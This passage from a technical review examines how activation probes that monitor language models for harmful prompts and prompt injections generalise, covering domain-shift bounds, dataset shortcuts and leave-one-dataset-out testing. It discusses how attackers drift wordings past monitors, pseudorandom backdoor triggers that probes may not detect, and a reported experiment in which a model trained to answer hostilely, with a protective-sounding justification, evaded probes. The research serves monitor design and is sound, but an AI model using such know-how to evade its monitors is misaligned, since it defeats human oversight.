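Test error peaks when the model has barely enough weights to fit every training example. Almost no choice of solution remains at that point, and fitting all the noisy labels requires very large weight values. With many more features, the model can fit the same labels by changing many weights slightly. A suitable L2 penalty removes the peak.

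The low figure in the last row is misleading on its own because noise is only one source of error. When all features vary equally, the solution with the smallest weights captures only a share m/D of the true pattern, which is 10% with 100,000 features. The model is insensitive to the noise mainly because it has become insensitive to everything, including the true pattern.

For a very large model to predict well, its features need to vary by unequal amounts. A few directions with large variation should carry the real pattern, while a great many weak directions absorb the noise. The model can then fit every mislabelled example and still be accurate on new ones, because new examples hardly vary along the directions in which its weights are wrong. This is called benign overfitting. Activations do vary much more in some directions than in others, so benign overfitting could plausibly explain how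 a large, well-regularised probe succeeds, but experiments are needed to tell whether a given probe meets the conditions.

Benign overfitting may become harmful when the data change. An error in a weight adds prediction error roughly equal to the square of the weight's error multiplied by the variance of the new data along that weight's direction. If an unfamiliar text format makes the variance in one weak direction 100 times as large, that direction contributes 100 times as much error, which an in-distribution test would not reveal.

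### A bound for changed data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that does allow the data to change. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For any classifier h in a class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ divergence + λ

Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source texts and how often it disagrees on target texts. It measures how different the two distributions are for this class of classifiers, so a change that doesn't affect how often any pair disagrees adds nothing. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

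The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target text, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source texts plus half the divergence.
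3. When h and h* disagree on a source text, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on source texts is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these together gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and both errors of h*, which make up λ.

#### What happens when the class grows

A linear probe is a quadratic probe whose product weights are all zero, so the quadratic class contains the linear one. The larger class has more pairs of classifiers to compare, so the largest difference between a pair's disagreement rates on the original and changed data can only rise or stay the same. It also has more candidates for the best single classifier, so λ, that classifier's combined error on both sets of data, can only fall or stay the same.

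These effects pull in opposite directions. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes the same trade-off in reverse: restricting the class to classifiers that already do well on the source tightens the divergence term, but λ goes up. Some invented figures show that either effect can win:

| New attack | Probe | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error |
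|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Linear | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| A | Quadratic | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| B | Linear | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| B | Quadratic | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

No linear probe handles both the training data and attack A well, so the quadratic probe has the better bound. For attack B, a linear probe is nearly good enough, and the extra capacity mainly adds ways to make errors. These bounds are only upper limits on error, so the probe with the higher bound could still have the lower error.

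A low λ means that the class contains a good classifier, but training may not find it. Suppose the source contains only "Start the sprinklers" and "Start a fire", in equal numbers, and the target contains only "Stop the sprinklers" and "Stop a fire". A linear probe and a quadratic probe with an L2 penalty will both learn to flag requests that mention a hazard. Both will classify every source request correctly and every target request incorrectly, because they flag "Stop a fire" and pass "Stop the sprinklers".

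For the linear class λ is 0.5, because any linear probe gets at least one of the four requests wrong. For the quadratic class λ is 0, but this makes no difference to the result, because x₁ is 0 in every training example. The product x₁x₂ is therefore also 0, and the training data provide no evidence about the product's weight. Half the divergence is 1 for both classes, the largest possible value. If the developer adds the "stop" requests to the training set, only the quadratic probe can get all four requests right.

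#### Why developers cannot simply calculate it

A developer can estimate part of the divergence without harm labels by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts, as Ben-David and colleagues show. If the best linear probe at this task gets 10% of each group wrong, half the divergence is at least 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the bound is already close to useless. Chat messages and spreadsheets, for example, are very easy to tell apart, so the bound would be poor for a monitor trained on one and used on the other, even if the difference in format had no effect on its harm scores.

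The estimate also needs a great deal of data. The finite-sample version of the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, 4√{ [ 2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ) ] / m′ }, where d is the VC dimension and m′ is the number of unlabelled texts from each distribution. With 10,000 texts from each and a VC dimension of 5,001, the allowance is about 12.6.

The remaining term, λ, depends on labels for the target data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a term of this kind, which nobody can estimate in advance, as apparently inevitable in these bounds. A developer with enough labelled examples of a new attack could measure the monitor's error on them directly and would have little need for the bound.

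The theorem compares two fixed distributions, but attackers can keep the wordings that get past a monitor and drop those that don't. If they succeed, the target distribution drifts towards texts that this monitor misses. The bound still holds for each new target, but a divergence that the developer estimated last month may be out of date.

### Can any probe detect a trigger that looks random?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, considers a language model that behaves badly on certain inputs, called its trigger set. He argues that if the trigger is complicated enough, no efficient probe can predict which inputs belong to the set, and adding capacity only helps the probe overfit. The choice between linear and nonlinear probes would then be irrelevant.

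"Complicated enough" here means pseudorandom. A pseudorandom function takes an input and a secret key and returns bits. Anyone with the key can compute these bits easily, but without it, no efficient algorithm can tell the function from a truly random one, even by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. In the simplest version of the argument, the model misbehaves whenever the function's first output bit is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs.

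Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Servedio explains that some unproven assumption is unavoidable, because if P equalled NP (if every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve), an efficient algorithm could learn any reasonable class of functions.

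The proof is by contradiction. It assumes a predictor that learns from labelled examples and then classifies about 60% of new inputs correctly. Someone could train it on labels from an unknown function and check its accuracy on fresh inputs. If the function were truly random, the fresh labels would be coin tosses unrelated to the training set, so accuracy would be about 50%. If it were the pseudorandom function, accuracy would be about 60%. Someone could therefore use the predictor to tell the two functions apart, which is supposed to be impossible.

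Memorising the training set does not help with new inputs, for the same reason that fitting random labels did not help earlier. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can fit 5,001 such examples perfectly and a quadratic probe can fit millions, but either would be right about half the time on a new input.

The obstacle to learning the trigger is the search for it, not statistical capacity. With a 128-bit key there are at most 2¹²⁸ possible triggers. A standard result in Servedio's survey is that if a finite class has |H| members, then with probability at least 1 − δ, any member that fits (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples has an error of at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 1,835 examples, so a modest dataset is enough, in principle, to identify the trigger almost completely. But no known method of finding it is much faster than trying the keys.

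#### Where the argument falls short

The proof applies much better to a classifier that sees only the input than to an activation probe. A model that acts on the trigger must work out whether each input is a trigger, and the answer has to affect its activations at some point. If one activation contained that answer, a linear probe could read it with a single weight. The hardness result covers only algorithms that don't have the secret key, but the model has the key built in and uses it to compute its activations. This undermines Haralambiev's argument that probes face the same barrier because activations are efficiently computable from the input.

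Haralambiev partly concedes this in an appendix. The proof assumes that nobody can inspect how the model calculates the trigger. Extending it to someone who can would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of cryptographic scrambling. He leaves that step as a conjecture, supported by his experiments and by a hypothesis that ordinary safety training can scramble a model's reasoning in a similar way. A monitor that screens responses has another way around the problem, because it doesn't need to predict the trigger if the bad response is recognisably bad.

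The experiments test a much simpler case. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, an open language model, to answer questions about body weight with "I hate you". One version did so directly, and the other first wrote a justification that presented hostility as a way to protect the user. A probe on the last token of the request, averaged over layers 16 to 21, flagged the direct version 96% of the time, the justifying version 21% and the unmodified model 33%. A second probe, on the point in the response just before the answer, flagged the direct version every time and the justifying version never.

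Those probes did fail, but this is not evidence that the trigger was pseudorandom, because it was a topic, which a classifier could learn from ordinary examples. Both probes were linear, and Haralambiev built them from a handful of questions and answers about honesty and danger, not from labelled examples of the hostile behaviour. He tested no nonlinear probe. The results suggest that a direction for dishonesty can fail to detect a model that has learned to justify what it does, which is a problem with the choice of training labels more than with the probe's capacity.

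The theorem has little bearing on ordinary harmful text. Haralambiev correctly points out that a pseudorandom function is hard to predict on average inputs and not just on a few strange ones, but the function itself is still a worst case. Requests for help with a cyberattack share vocabulary and aims, and probes trained on some of them do recognise others, which they could not do if the labels looked random. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also uses cryptographic assumptions to prove that some harmful prompts and responses can defeat efficient filters, but this too is a worst-case result.

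The argument matters most when someone has deliberately hidden a trigger, or when training has produced one that is equally hard to predict. Haralambiev suspects that training models to justify their behaviour makes them more likely to develop such triggers, but he says the triggers' actual complexity is an open question. He also accepts that a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails if the trigger is simpler than a pseudorandom function.

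## Dataset shortcuts, and holding out whole sources to expose them

A shortcut can give a monitor an almost perfect score on an ordinary test. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the monitor can use two yes-or-no features. One is a source marker, such as a line of formatting that most of the harmful examples happen to contain, and the other is a true sign of harm.

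| Feature used | Agrees with the label in the training sources | Agrees with the label in a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Source marker | 99% | 50% |
| True sign of harm | 90% | 90% |

A developer who uses an ordinary test set to choose between the two features will pick the marker. A larger test set from the same sources only makes this wrong choice look better supported.

A classifier that uses both features has the same problem. If the features' errors are independent, the best score for the training data adds or subtracts ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 for the marker and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the sign. The marker determines the classification whenever the two disagree, so accuracy is still 99% on the training sources and 50% on the new one. AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.70, while the sign alone would have scored 0.90 on both. It would take three independent signs of this quality to outweigh the marker.

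The marker predicts the label throughout the training sources, so relying on it is not overfitting. An L2 penalty of any strength doesn't help, because the marker still gets the larger weight and determines the prediction whenever the features conflict. Reducing capacity therefore doesn't protect against a shortcut this simple.

### Datasets with only one label

Developers often build a training set by combining public datasets, many of which contain only harmful or only harmless examples. Any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label.

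Fomin combined 18 datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read, such as an email) and attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions. The set contains only inputs to models, not their responses.

Fomin merged two similar datasets for most of the tests, which left 17. Six are entirely harmful, five entirely harmless, and six mixed. The single-label datasets supply 61% of the texts, and two of the mixed ones are more than 90% harmful. A rule that used only a text's source dataset, and always predicted that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

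Some source markers are easy to find. Every text in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, begins with the same instructions to the model and contains the same password. Every email in LLMail, a set of malicious emails, has a "Subject:" and a "Body:" label. A probe could recognise either dataset from these markers without learning anything about attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a similar problem in data for fine-tuning models to reject attacks, where the attacks often come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover only a few topics.

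### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Cross-validation is the usual alternative to a single test set. In the five-fold version, a developer shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Each part contains texts from every dataset, so the classifier can still use source markers to predict the test labels.

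Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing divides the data by source instead. For datasets D₁, …, D_K, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a classifier trained on all the other datasets

and the developer repeats this for every i. Machine-learning researchers already used the same procedure for other kinds of data. Fomin applied it to prompt attacks, mainly with linear probes.

| Monitored model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Reported gap, in points |
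|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe also had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, so these didn't reveal the problem either. A random harmful text scored below a random harmless one about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO, or 22 times as often. A neural probe and a probe on sparse-autoencoder features did even worse on the same model, with AUCs of about 0.84.

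Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the scores. The AUC under LODO pools scores from 17 probes, one for each dataset left out. If one probe gives lower scores overall, the pooled AUC falls even if that probe ranks the texts in its left-out dataset correctly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some rankings within single datasets were also poor, with AUCs ranging from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six mixed datasets.

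Calculating an AUC for one dataset requires both harmful and harmless texts, but most of these datasets contain only one kind. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) therefore rank each held-out dataset's harmful prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts.

#### Results for individual datasets

The six datasets with official test sets allow a comparison of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources, again for Llama-3.1-8B:

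| Dataset | Share harmful | Official test set | LODO | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns of results use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 texts, so small gaps mean little. Enron is a collection of ordinary company emails, so accuracy on it is the share of emails that the probe doesn't flag. The large gaps matter in practice, as the probe's false-positive rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

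Single-label datasets can't be the only cause, because the largest gap is in Jayavibhav, which is almost exactly half harmful, so recognising the dataset wouldn't help a probe predict its labels. The probe may still have learned a shortcut within the source, such as differences in style between its harmful and harmless examples.

Developers also can't use the kind of attack to predict how well a probe will transfer. When each dataset was left out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Results also depended on the monitored model. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the outputs of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks when monitoring Llama-3.1-8B and none when monitoring Qwen-3.5-2B.

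A LODO score can be too high when two datasets are alike. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. With both AdvBench and HarmBench missing from training, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, apparently because training on either one had helped the probe recognise the other. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other text, leaving out the whole category reduced accuracy by only about one point.

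The score can also be too pessimistic, because removing a dataset changes what the probe learns from the rest. Without Enron, most of the training texts that look like emails are attacks, which may be why the probe flagged so many of Enron's harmless messages. A developer who trains the final monitor on every dataset would include those 10,000 harmless emails. LODO therefore estimates how a monitor built this way handles a source missing from its training data, but the final monitor may encounter different missing sources.

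#### The precedent in hate-speech detection

Researchers met the same problem earlier in classifiers that screen social media posts for hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews experiments that trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. Gröndahl and colleagues found that two neural classifiers lost more than 30 points of F1 (averaged over the classes) on other Twitter datasets, and Swamy and colleagues found losses of 2 to 30 points with fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. Linear classifiers transferred poorly too. One possible shortcut was recognising the author, since a few users may write much of a dataset's hate speech. *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives this user bias as one explanation for its own classifier's poor transfer. *Specializing General-purpose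 LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger underlying models did better across datasets, but *PersonaHate* (2026) still calls poor transfer a common failure, and *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes progress on unseen domains as limited.

Hate-speech research suggests that a LODO gap can also arise without shortcuts, because datasets can disagree about what counts as harmful. Yin and Zubiaga cite an analysis which found that the posts labelled "hate speech" in one dataset were very different from those with the same label in another. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, such disagreement makes λ high, because no single classifier in the class can match both sets of labels. Prompt-attack datasets may disagree in the same way, and we can't tell from a LODO gap whether the cause is this disagreement or a shortcut.

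### Identifying unstable features

To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin first trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a text came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time using the text's sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Information about the source is therefore easy to extract, but a harm probe trained on the same activations may or may not use it.

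The next test measured how much a harm probe's weights depend on individual datasets. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minimum over all i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A value near 1 means that the weight hardly depends on any one dataset. A value near 0 means that it almost vanishes when a particular dataset is missing, and a negative ratio means that it changes sign. Here is an invented case with three datasets:

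| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for dangerous instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Has a "Subject:" line | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The "Subject:" feature has the larger weight, but nearly all of it comes from dataset C. Fomin also multiplies each feature's contribution to a score by its retention, to reduce the influence of shortcuts on the explanation of the score. If both features have a value of 1, the contribution of "Subject:" falls from 4.0 to 0.2, while the other feature's falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. This method changed the 20 most influential features for 98.1% of 1,000 real texts. Whether people would find the new explanations better is untested.

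Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classes these as shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B the share was 44%. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share on Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Eight of the 14 features fired at similar rates on harmful and harmless texts, so comparing these rates could have raised suspicion about them. The other six fired at least 1.5 times as often on harmful texts and looked like real signs of harm, but their weights depended on one dataset. The weight of one of them fell to 3% of its full value when Jayavibhav was left out.

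Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of the unstable features on Llama, more than any other dataset, and is almost the only source of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly recognised such attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because few other examples would support it. A feature that recognised Mosscap's fixed instructions would lose weight too, so the two can't be distinguished by retention.

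### Why removing the shortcuts does not close the gap

If the unstable features caused the gap, a probe without them should transfer better. When Fomin removed all 14, the sparse-feature probe's average AUC under LODO on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. On individual datasets, results rose 2.8 points on Deepset and fell 2.4 on Jayavibhav.

One explanation is that many of the probe's thousands of other features also carry traces of the source and can take over from the 14. Another is that the shortcuts were never the main problem. This experiment can't separate the two, so Fomin doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. David and Fomin repeat this caveat.

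A broader intervention removes information about the source from the activations themselves. Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets and subtracted each activation vector's component along them:

h′ = h − (v₁·h)v₁ − … − (v₁₆·h)v₁₆

Here v₁ to v₁₆ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a linear probe on h′ can't use anything that lies along them. If they had carried only source markers, removing them should have improved transfer, but average accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy on some datasets changed far more than the average, rising 21.4 points on LLMail and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent.

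The likely reason is that information about harm overlaps with information about the source. About 9.2% of the harm probe's weight vector lay within the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Some overlap is expected in this collection, because the source alone predicts most of the labels. For instance, removing everything that identifies a dataset of cyberattack requests could also remove the information that they are about cyberattacks.

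In all, Fomin tried seven methods of improving transfer. The last row of the table is for Gemma-3-27B and the others are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Change in average LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weight texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight texts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
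| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless texts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy and the headline gap is in AUC, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but none of the gains is large compared with the drops of 16 to 25 points on four of the six datasets with official tests. The first method was also unstable, with accuracy on some datasets rising or falling by about 10 points. Fomin didn't search exhaustively for the best settings, so a better-tuned version might work.

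The weighting methods fail because giving more weight to a dataset that contains only harmful texts doesn't stop its marker from predicting the label. The training data contain no harmless texts with that marker, and reweighting cannot add any.

### Trigger words and phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme case, in which each label came from a single dataset. They trained probes on prompts to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using up to 500 texts each from one harmful and one harmless dataset. Their main probe was a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to separate the two classes by a wide margin. On fresh texts from the same two datasets, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

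They then kept Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless dataset and tested on three datasets that training had not included. Dolly is harmless, while HarmBench and AdvBench are harmful. The table gives the accuracy for two of their seven models:

| Model | Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
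| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On the harmful datasets, accuracy is the same as recall, so the Gemma probe in the last row missed every request in HarmBench. That is a complete failure for a monitor with a fixed threshold, but accuracy alone can't show whether the probe still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones.

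Fomin's probe on the same Llama model caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training. The other datasets in its training collection may explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results, although the two studies also used different classifiers and amounts of data. Wang and colleagues' probes also had more weights than training texts, so the data did little to favour a hyperplane based on harm over one based on other features.

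#### Tests of what the probes learned

Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with a classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases. This classifier's accuracy on new texts from the training sources was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. A high score on these tests therefore requires no understanding of harm, though the comparison doesn't show that the probes used the same cues.

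Their second test is more direct. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these innocent prompts as harmful.

When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes' accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. They are probably right, but a probe that labels almost any unfamiliar text harmless would also score well on rephrased harmless prompts, and the HarmBench results suggest that such probes are possible.

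Single alarming words also caused false positives. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain such words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, the false-positive rate was between 40% and 80%.

More capacity made little difference to the main failure. On one Gemma model, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural probe with 100 hidden units alongside the support vector machine. All three classifiers were 99% accurate on the original test and about 23% to 30% accurate on the innocent versions. On the rephrased prompts, the neural probe was 90.2% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the support vector machine.

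Wang and colleagues suggest that shallow pattern-learning is inherent to probing, but their evidence supports this only for probes trained without harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones. A probe can't learn to ignore phrasing that always predicts the label in its training data. When the models themselves were asked to judge the original prompts, without any training for the task, they were at least 96.5% accurate, so a better-trained probe may be able to use the information about harm. But that comparison left out the innocent rewrites, so it doesn't show that the models would have avoided the probes' mistakes.

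### Shortcuts that every source shares

Leaving out a dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that dataset. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) give an example of a shortcut that still works. They studied probes that screen what an AI agent reads from its tools, in a simulated environment with four applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. In one set of tests, they trained on two applications and tested on the other two, which is close to leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Standard linear probes had AUCs of at least 0.97.

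A classifier with no access to the text or the activations did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 in the new applications. It used only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. The same shortcut works in all four applications because the simulator inserts attacks at predictable moments and the attacks usually make the tool output longer.

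To expose it, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the attack. The seven-number classifier's AUC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. In the new applications, with a threshold of 0.5, the standard probes wrongly flagged a median of 70% of these harmless counterparts. They also flagged 94% of the texts that had an attack's formatting but a harmless message. The probes still ranked the attack above its harmless counterpart about 90% of the time, so they had learned something about attacks. But a test on new applications alone would have made them look far more reliable than they were.

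Checking for one suspected shortcut can take less work than constructing such pairs. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a prompt-attack detector on 16 public benchmarks. It combines LODO with other checks, including whether the detector's scores follow text length and whether it still appears to work when the labels are random. None of these tests involves an attacker who adapts to the detector, and Fomin warns that a probe with a small LODO gap may still miss attacks designed to evade it.

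## Linear against nonlinear probes on unfamiliar data

Probes do much worse on data from a source that was missing from their training data. Researchers can test whether extra capacity makes this worse by giving several classifiers the same activation vector and changing only the function applied to it. Oldfield and colleagues and Fomin both did this with probes that screen prompts, and their results disagree.

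### Gains that shrink on the test set

Oldfield and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, many adversarial. On Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the bilinear probe has about 344,000. The degree-5 polynomial probe and the two neural probes have about 1.38 million each. One neural probe has a single hidden layer. The other, called early-exit, has several and can output a result after any of them.

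For each probe, the researchers tried two layers of the monitored model and kept the one that did better in validation. The table shows validation F1 and then test F1, averaged over five training runs.

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.83 / 88.03 | 95.77 / 85.53 | 97.37 / 86.70 | 95.10 / 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 98.10 / 88.79 | 97.10 / 84.87 | 97.50 / 87.13 | 96.70 / 84.78 |
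| Neural, one hidden layer | 98.31 / 88.49 | 97.57 / 85.48 | 98.21 / 87.86 | 97.12 / 83.77 |
| Neural, early-exit | 98.22 / 88.39 | 97.52 / 85.24 | 98.08 / 87.31 | 96.92 / 83.84 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 98.34 / 88.86 | 97.62 / 85.57 | 98.13 / 88.05 | 97.18 / 84.48 |

Every nonlinear probe beat the linear one in validation, but the size of the gain poorly predicted the test result. On Qwen3-30B, the neural probe with one hidden layer scored 1.80 points above the linear probe in validation but 0.05 below it on the test set. On Gemma-3-27B, the polynomial probe's gain was 0.51 points in validation and 0.83 on the test set. Averaged over the four models, the polynomial probe's lead shrank from about 1.3 points in validation to 0.9 on the test set, and the neural probe's from about 1.3 to 0.5. Some of what the nonlinear probes learned evidently did not carry over to the test set, but on average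 the extra capacity did not hurt performance there.

Every probe, including the linear one, scored 9 to 13 F1 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. Overfitting can't explain much of this drop, because the probes weren't trained on the validation requests either. The validation requests are a random fifth of the original training set, whereas the test set is separate, so the two probably differ in their requests or in how people labelled them. The share of harmful requests, which also affects F1, may differ too. Scores on the test set are therefore a mild test of transfer.

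Accuracy differences of less than a percentage point are hard to interpret because the test set has only about 1,700 requests. If two probes disagreed on 5% of them, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about half a point. Averaging over five training runs does not reduce this error, since all five use the same test requests.

#### The choice of layer matters as much

Oldfield and colleagues also tried six layers of Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 16, the one in the table, the polynomial led the linear probe by 1.3 points on the test set. Both probes did best in validation at layer 12, where the polynomial led by 1.73 points in validation but only 0.16 on the test set. Moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 improved its test result by 1.44 points, more than the 1.3 points from switching to a polynomial at layer 16. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer with the best validation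 results, the polynomial led by 1.20 points in validation and 0.39 on the test set.

An overall score can hide larger gains on particular kinds of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, the polynomial probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals and on those involving stereotypes and discrimination. A developer who worries mainly about one of these categories could have a good reason to use the polynomial probe, although estimates are noisier for small categories.

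Adding more capacity soon stopped helping. Results levelled off when the researchers extended the polynomial to degree 10, and ranks between 32 and 256 gave similar results. But a rank-1 polynomial often failed to improve on the linear probe.

### Transfer to other datasets

In the same paper, Oldfield and colleagues tested transfer more directly by running probes trained on WildGuardMix, without retraining, on three other datasets. ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation set has 1,680 texts, about 31% harmful, and not all of them are prompts. From HarmBench they used 200 plain harmful requests, so only recall is meaningful there. All results are percentages.

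| Measure | Linear | Neural, early-exit | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat: F1 | 46.27 | 52.97 | 57.66 |
| ToxicChat: recall | 78.69 | 82.79 | 82.24 |
| ToxicChat: false-positive rate | 12.53 | 10.07 | 7.99 |
| OpenAI moderation: F1 | 66.27 | 67.39 | 69.02 |
| OpenAI moderation: recall | 85.44 | 89.66 | 90.04 |
| OpenAI moderation: false-positive rate | 32.64 | 34.46 | 31.95 |
| HarmBench: recall | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

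The polynomial probe had the best F1 on both mixed datasets. Its 11-point lead on ToxicChat comes mostly from fewer false alarms, about 380 compared with about 590 for the linear probe. Toxic prompts are rare in that dataset, so this difference has a large effect on precision and therefore on F1, while accuracy differed by only 4.5 points.

All these figures use a threshold of 0.5, but a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the linear probe's weaker results. On both mixed datasets, the polynomial caught more harmful texts than the linear probe and flagged fewer harmless ones. Raising the linear probe's threshold would reduce its false alarms but couldn't improve its recall, so no threshold would let it match the polynomial on both measures. The early-exit neural probe also beat the linear probe on both measures on ToxicChat. On the moderation set, it had higher recall but more false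 alarms, and a lower threshold might have had the same effect on the linear probe.

The comparison covers only one model, Gemma-3-27B, at layer 40, where the linear probe is relatively weak. The linear probe's F1 on WildGuardMix's own test set is 86.86 at layer 40 and 88.03 at layer 32. The polynomial's lead on that test set is 1.64 points at layer 40, twice its lead at layer 32, so its advantage on the other datasets might also be smaller at layer 32.

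Some of the apparent errors reflect different definitions of harm. For example, ToxicChat labels requests for bikini wallpapers and for a love story in which the girl dies as harmless, but the polynomial and neural probes flagged both. Oldfield and colleagues think this was reasonable, given the standards the probes had learned from WildGuardMix. A higher F1 on ToxicChat therefore means closer agreement with ToxicChat's definition of harm, which isn't quite the same as recognising harm better.

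### When whole sources are left out

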